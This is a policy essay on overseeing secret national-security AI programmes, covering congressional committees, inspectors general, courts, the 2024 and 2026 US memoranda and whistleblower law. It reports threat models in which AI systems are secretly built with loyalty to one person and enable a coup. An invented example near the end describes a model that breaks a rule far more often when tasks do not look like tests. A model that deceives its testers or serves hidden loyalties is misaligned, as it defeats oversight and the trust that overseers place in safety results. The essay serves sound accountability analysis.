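In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a government needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. Stix and colleagues warn that highly capable AI systems could do much of these people's work for a small group. In one of their scenarios, an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and use it to write persuasive material, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. They may begin with harmless aims and only gradually turn to personal ones.

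Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar described three routes to such a coup in an April 2025 study for Forethought. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone could secretly build loyalty to one person into systems that others trust, including military ones. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking or weapons design. Secrecy helps with all three, because nobody else can check whom a system obeys or what it can do.

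Outsiders might also see no warning signs. Stix and colleagues argue that if AI systems improved mainly through better software, the developer would need no extra hardware. Satellite images and chip records might reveal a new data centre, but they would not show this change.

Kokotajlo thought that company leaders would tell the president about a secret AGI project even if they wanted power for themselves. If they kept it from him and an employee exposed it, he might shut it down. If he was already involved, he would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. This account of their motives is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. It also assumes that the president would share the leaders' interest in secrecy, but he might take over the project instead.

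Some readers doubted that openness would spread power. One argued that whoever sets a superhuman system's goals will have the power, that publicity would only prompt the government to take control, and that no existing method could combine everyone's preferences into a set of goals. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that openness would share power equally. But the public can demand laws, court cases or a pause only if it knows about the system.

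People who care most about spreading power may find the middle position too cautious, because a developer that protected its weights would still control the model, however much others knew about it. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* treats concentrated power as the main concern and favours complete technical openness. Publishing the weights would give other people the model too, including those who wanted to use it for attacks.

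### From company secrets to state secrets

Stix and colleagues studied companies but noted that many of their concerns would remain if companies merged with a government project. Some parts of Kokotajlo's argument would apply more strongly to such a project, and others less strongly.

| Claim | At a company | In a classified state programme |
|---|---|---|
| Few people know what the system can do | The need for sales usually limits the delay | Secrecy can last as long as the funding |
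| The judges have an interest in the answer | They want profit and a lead over competitors | They want a lead over other states, and bigger budgets |
| Outsiders would catch more faults | The company can invite them in | Officials must first clear them or declassify the material |
| Rivals learn the essentials anyway | Company security is often weaker | Security is tighter, but more spies are trying to get in |

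The argument applies less to the classified programmes known so far, because the American deployments adapt commercial models and outside researchers can find some of the faults in the public versions. They cannot examine what a company changed when it adapted a model, or how the adapted model behaves with secret documents. If a state project trained its own frontier model, outside researchers would have nothing to test.

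Such a project could not adopt Kokotajlo's plan for 10,000 outside researchers without giving up much of its secrecy. A government could in principle recruit thousands of testers who already hold clearances, but few of them know how to look for alignment faults, and the citizenship rule excludes many of the people who do. The testers would also need access to the project's compartments, and each one could leak information.

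The danger of concentrated power also changes when the state runs the project. A company executive who wanted to seize power would have to overcome the government, while a president already commands the armed forces. A state project would have legal duties to more people than a company does, but its leaders could use secrecy law against anyone who objected. More than two dozen people talked to Mills about the models inside Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas staff on a classified programme could go to prison for a similar conversation.

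## Who can check a secret programme

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser to the US National Security Council, published *The Double Black Box* in 2025. The outer box is the secrecy around government decisions, and the inner box is the AI model used to make them, which nobody can fully explain. In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks said secrecy makes it harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, to make them justify their decisions, and to hold them accountable.

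Democracies usually deal with secrecy by giving a few overseers access to secret programmes. With AI, the officials running those programmes may be unable to answer the overseers' questions. Suppose a model mistakes a village for a missile site and recommends bombing it. An official could tell a committee the model's error rate but might not know why it made this mistake. The model can produce an explanation, but Deeks warned that the explanation may be made up.

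Her interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, objected that people also give false reasons for what they do, often without realising it. Deeks replied that Congress can keep questioning an official until the explanation makes sense or clearly does not. Testers can give a model the same task 10,000 times, which makes it easier to check than a person in that respect. This helps only overseers who are allowed to run the tests or see the results.

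### Deeks's remedies and Patel's objections

Deeks relies mainly on Congress. She wants a law governing high-risk national security AI, by which she mostly means systems that can kill people or lead to their detention. The president would personally approve the riskiest uses, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. Presidents already do this for covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that the government intends to be able to deny. She would also keep AI out of nuclear command and control, create a joint congressional committee on AI, and set up an independent board of experts with security clearances.

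These measures would let overseers see more of a secret programme, but mostly not how its AI systems reach their decisions. Deeks expects the measures to have some indirect effect on that second problem. If committees always asked why a system had chosen one target over another, officials would have a reason to buy systems whose choices could be explained. Congress could also cut off a system's funding until it became accurate enough.

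Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, agreed that reporting to Congress would be an improvement. But in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) pointed out that the covert-action model assumes separate, identifiable decisions. A system that helps battlefield commanders may run all day. If it ranked 500 possible targets a day, it would make 182,500 recommendations a year, and no committee could read them all. Congress would have to choose which ones to hear about, and Patel doubted that its members and staff had the expertise to judge what they received.

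Congress could partly solve this by asking for notice of each new use, each change of model and each serious accident. The number of reports would be manageable, but Congress would not learn when officials had gradually come to trust a system too much.

Deeks also called for "radical transparency" about why the military uses AI and how it tests its systems. Patel expected agencies to respond with boilerplate. She preferred that Congress order the release of particular documents, as it did with important rulings of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret. Those rulings were published with parts blacked out, but the public still learned how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules.

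The expert board would be modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body inside the executive branch whose members can see classified information. That board proved fragile in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members and left it without the quorum it needs for most formal decisions.

A joint committee on AI looked more likely after the November 2026 elections, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special AI panel. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee but lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December.

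### What each overseer may see

| Overseer | What it may see | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services and appropriations committees | The purpose, milestones and cost of special access programmes | Every March, and 30 days before a new programme starts | The reports need not cover how a model behaves |
| Eight senior members of those committees | The same information on waived programmes | When the defence secretary withholds it from the full committees | They have little or no help from staff |
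| Intelligence committees | Intelligence activities | Continuously, in principle | They depend on agencies to tell them what matters |
| Inspectors general | Almost any record in their own agency | At any time | The president can dismiss them |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Pentagon records, but much less from intelligence agencies | Usually when Congress asks | It cannot sue for many intelligence records |
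| Courts | Evidence in a particular case | After somebody sues | The government can withhold secrets |

Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code sets the rules for the Pentagon's special access programmes. The defence secretary can leave information out of the annual reports to Congress if including it would harm national security. He must then give that information, with his reasons, to the chair and the senior minority member of the armed services and appropriations committees in each house, usually counted as eight people. This group is different from the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders and heads of the intelligence committees who are told about the most sensitive covert actions.

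These reports suit a programme that builds an aircraft over ten years, because delays and rising costs are often the first signs of trouble. An AI programme can stay on time and within budget while its model gives wrong answers. By April, it may also have replaced the model described in its March report. Congress's defence act for 2025 also requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of one kind of system, lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029.

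Someone briefed on a secret programme may still be unable to judge it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a briefing on the National Security Agency's secret warrantless surveillance of Americans. He then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff. He kept a sealed copy. The public learned of the surveillance only when the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

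The committees have cleared staff for ordinary classified work, but few are likely to have trained a language model. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. One member with relevant knowledge, Representative Jay Obernolte, is not among the eight. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes him as a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI.

When control of Congress changes in January 2027, the list of people told about waived programmes may hardly change, because it already includes members of both parties. The Democrats will gain control of hearings and subpoenas, which they could use to investigate a programme they already suspect has problems. But as Deeks warned, members may not know which incidents to look into.

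### Watchdogs inside the government

An inspector general investigates waste, crime and mismanagement inside an agency and reports to the agency's head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general could read the blacked-out section on system oversight in the OpenAI contract, interview the people who run the system and demand its test results. The defence secretary may stop an investigation to protect national security but must tell Congress why. Investigators must also be granted access to the relevant compartments, which can slow them down.

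An inspector general's independence depends partly on job security. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

GAO has cleared auditors and a team of scientists and engineers, so it is better equipped than most overseers to examine an AI system. It regularly audits weapons programmes, including some secret ones, but has much weaker access to intelligence agencies. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and the agencies can refuse to give it information about their sources, methods and operations.

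Agencies' own lawyers may be able to stop a programme before it does harm. In the podcast, Deeks said they do important work that outsiders rarely see, but she thought they would lose influence to engineers unless they joined projects at the design stage. She described an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues that shows why. Three groups, totalling 52 programmers, wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the same driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets because they differed on questions such as how to treat repeated offences and very brief speeding. A lawyer who approved only the sentence "the system follows the speed limit" would not have reviewed those decisions.

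Lawyers also need to be free to object. The Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, said at the event that intelligence officials under Trump now had to give the president what he wanted or be fired. Rozenshtein added that a president could use AI to monitor whether government workers were following his priorities. Lederman was giving his own view, but the dismissals of the inspectors general show that the risk of being fired is real.

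### Courts and state secrets

A court can examine a secret AI programme only if somebody sues, and that person must show that the programme harmed them. Few people could do this. For example, a traveller marked as a threat by an algorithm might never learn that the algorithm existed.

If a case does begin, the government can claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of an Air Force B-29 that was testing secret equipment, and they asked for the accident report. The Court let the government withhold it without any judge reading it. In 2000, a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report. It described missing heat shields and an engine fire, and the families said it contained nothing secret about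 the equipment. Judges refused to reopen the case. The government could easily withhold a report on a fault in a secret AI system in the same way, since the report would probably describe the system itself.

Surveillance is a partial exception because judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court see classified evidence. Deeks thought they would ask questions if the government relied on an AI tool to justify watching someone. Patel was less sure that they would demand training data and error rates, and wanted Congress to require both. Section 702 allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad and covered nearly 300,000 targets in 2024. The court does not approve each target, but it periodically reviews the programme's general rules and could add conditions on AI.

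Deeks said she did not put much hope in the courts. Anthropic could bring its case because it had a contract to lose and enough money to sue.

### What information lawsuits can uncover

Journalists and campaigners can sue for records without showing that a programme harmed them. The Intercept worked with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, to get 400-odd pages on the Pentagon's AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted. In a records lawsuit, a judge can order officials to justify their redactions and read the hidden text privately, but judges usually defer to the government on what would damage national security.

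The request for "minimal refusal rates" became public because officials left it readable in the disputed version of OpenAI's contract. They blacked out the matching section of the later version, so anyone who read only that version would not know what had been under discussion.

The suit also showed how hard it is to tell whether a released document is the final version. After the Pentagon's lawyer withdrew his confirmation that the disputed version was final, a Pentagon official told The Intercept that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full account of the mistake and then stopped replying. The lawyer later said the government would provide the correct document but gave no date. The lawsuit had forced the Pentagon to release records, but reporters still had to rely on the Pentagon to identify the contract.

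Some records requests produce almost nothing. The Air Force Research Laboratory had paid more than $100,000 to a company that does generative AI work for the military. When reporters asked for the records, the laboratory sent many pages that were completely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions*. The response still confirmed that the laboratory had bought something. For a more sensitive programme, an agency can refuse to say whether any records exist.

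### The 2024 framework

On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to military and intelligence systems that the government's ordinary AI rules did not cover, and divided uses of AI into broad groups.

Agencies were not allowed to use AI to track people solely because they had exercised a constitutional right, to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also could not remove humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only after rigorous testing and with trained people in charge.

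"High-impact" uses were allowed under extra safeguards. Such uses included labelling someone a terrorist and identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military action. An agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it after deployment. Where practicable, somebody who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it. Each agency also had to send the national security adviser a yearly list of its high-impact uses.

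An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following them would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer could not waive the bans. The officer had to report each waiver to the agency's head and the national security adviser within three days, but the public would learn only the number of waivers.

Lawyers and former officials interviewed by Just Security found much to praise but noted that the government was mostly supervising itself. Deeks pointed out that agencies did not have to report anything to Congress. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, said intelligence agencies would be "grading [their] own homework" if they also controlled the waivers. Patel thought most of the bans were very narrow. An agency that wanted to track a protester could usually cite a reason besides the protest,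 and a ban on tracking someone "solely" for protesting would then not apply.

Agencies had until April 2025 to begin following the safeguards. Little more than a year later, on 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, by 3 September, along with a classified annex. The government does not seem to have published the replacement.

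Some limits remain. The Constitution and surveillance law still apply, and the new memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias. It also requires testing and says commanders and agency heads remain accountable. The Pentagon keeps its directive on autonomous weapons, though Trump told it to issue an update. Agencies may also have kept some procedures set up under Biden. But the memorandum has no list of banned uses like the old one, no yearly inventory of high-impact systems and no duty to publish the number of waivers. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

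The memorandum also weakens companies as a check. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can block, degrade or materially change a system without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, with limited exceptions that they report to the White House. Deeks had counted companies among the unofficial checks on the government. She had already become more pessimistic about them, because they seemed to care less about ethics than when she began the book.

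### A researcher who thinks a model is deceiving its testers

In an invented example, a contractor's engineer works on a classified language model at an intelligence agency. The model must never change an analyst's source notes. She gives it 200 tasks that look like tests and 200 similar tasks that look like ordinary work. It breaks the rule twice on the test-like tasks and 30 times on the others. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap. The model may be recognising tests and behaving better in them, but the two sets of tasks may also differ in some way she has missed.

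The researcher can first tell a supervisor or tester who has access to the same compartment. This is the quickest way to get the experiment repeated, and it breaks no secrecy rule. She must keep her notes on the classified network. She cannot assume she may tell anyone senior, because even her company's chief executive may not be cleared for the programme.

If a supervisor tells a researcher to drop a complaint, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives her a route to Congress, even if she works for a contractor. She takes the complaint to the inspector general, who decides whether it is an "urgent concern". The term covers a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information, as well as lying to Congress about such an activity. It does not cover differences of opinion about public policy.

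Her case should fit, because a model that behaves well only when tested makes the agency's safety results unreliable. Officials might reply that experts disagree about what her experiment means. Her complaint would be stronger if she described the experiment exactly and left out her wider views on AI. It would be stronger still if the agency had told a committee that the model always obeyed the rule.

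The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and pass it to the agency's head, who then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Congress should therefore have a credible complaint within 21 days, though there is no deadline for fixing the model. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the complainant can still approach the committees after giving notice and following instructions on how to do so securely.

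The process can fail even when an inspector general supports the complaint. On 12 August 2019 an intelligence official complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress received it on 25 September, after a public row.

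The law forbids officials to take away a contract researcher's clearance as punishment for lawfully reporting wrongdoing. If they do, she can appeal within the agency and then ask for a review by a panel of inspectors general, which can recommend a remedy. She may struggle to prove the motive, because officials can cite an old debt or an unreported foreign friend as the reason. When Congress created this protection in 2014, it told reviewers to give the agency's view of the security threat "utmost deference". Courts generally will not second-guess a clearance decision. The agency could also leave her clearance in place and tell her employer that it no longer needs her on the project.

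| Person she might tell | Is it lawful? | What she risks |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor with the same access | Yes | Retaliation, which the law forbids |
| The inspector general | Yes | Retaliation, which the law forbids |
| An intelligence committee, through the proper procedure | Yes | Retaliation, which the law forbids |
| A journalist | No | Her job, her clearance and prosecution |
| An uncleared alignment expert | No | Her job, her clearance and prosecution |

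The last two rows carry the same penalties because neither recipient is authorised. Even an alignment expert who kept the secret and found the fault would have had no right to be told. The engineer could talk to the expert about published research on models that recognise when they are being tested, provided she revealed nothing about the programme. She could also ask the agency to bring in the expert, but an outsider without a clearance might wait about eight months for one. The 1998 act does not require the inspector general or the committees to consult someone who can judge the experiment.

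If the model belonged to a Pentagon programme outside intelligence, the 1998 act would not apply, but another law protects employees of defence contractors who tell an inspector general, GAO or a member of Congress about gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The secrecy rules would still limit what she could tell each of them.

### The federal bill and state laws

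Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that someone has broken the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that this protection was inadequate because the risks that worried them were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). For example, no general US law forbids a model from deceiving its testers.

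The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close part of that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. In September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

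The act could help the engineer if her employer counted as an AI company and fired her. But protection from dismissal would not permit her to share classified information with someone not cleared to receive it.

State laws protect her even less. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this protection mainly to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, which would exclude much classified work. Nor can a state authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets.

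New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws too. A draft that Obernolte released in June would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena reports that a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers report safety incidents and accept independent review, but it had not had a hearing as of September.

### The case for closed oversight

Defenders of closed oversight can point out that a cleared inspector sees the real contract and test results, while the public gets redacted copies. Officials may also speak more frankly in a closed session, and rivals learn nothing from their answers. Limiting the number of overseers also limits leaks. During the Manhattan Project, a few congressional leaders approved the money, and the project stayed largely secret within the United States.

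Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the 2026 memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Supporters can also defend this arrangement on democratic grounds. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces and can dismiss officers who misuse a system. Outside overseers may slow down urgent work, and the companies that want to limit it are unelected.

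Deeks's own proposals accept much of this secrecy. The president would approve risky systems and Congress would hear about them, both in secret. She objects to secrecy that leaves the executive to judge itself. The chain of command establishes who must obey an order, but it gives officers little reason to look for faults in a system their superiors want to use.

Closed oversight is easiest to defend when the overseers are independent of the people they check and can understand what they see. The United States falls short on both conditions. The president has dismissed many of the inspectors general, and the eight members of Congress told about waived programmes may have no technical experts to consult. Publishing everything would not fix either problem. Letting the eight members consult a few cleared specialists would help with the second and add very little risk of a leak.

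Allies could provide another check without opening a programme to the public. Deeks suggested that countries sharing intelligence or fighting alongside the United States could ask how its systems work before relying on them. These allies have some bargaining power because the United States wants their cooperation, although they may keep quiet to protect the relationship.

### Britain's committee

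The main parliamentary check on Britain's secret agencies is the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair. They can request secret material from MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some other intelligence bodies, and only a minister can refuse. They generally cannot look into an operation that is still under way, so an AI system in continuous use might go unexamined for a long time.

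The committee sends its reports to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages before publication. The committee marks most of these gaps with asterisks, so readers know that something is missing. The prime minister can also delay publication. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but it did not come out until July 2020, partly because an election intervened and the new committee took months to form.

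Another British overseer, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, gets technical advice from the Technology Advisory Panel, a group of scientists and other specialists. The commissioner is a senior judge who supervises how the agencies use their surveillance powers. The panel closely resembles the expert board Deeks proposed, but it advises on surveillance and would not review a military model that chose targets.
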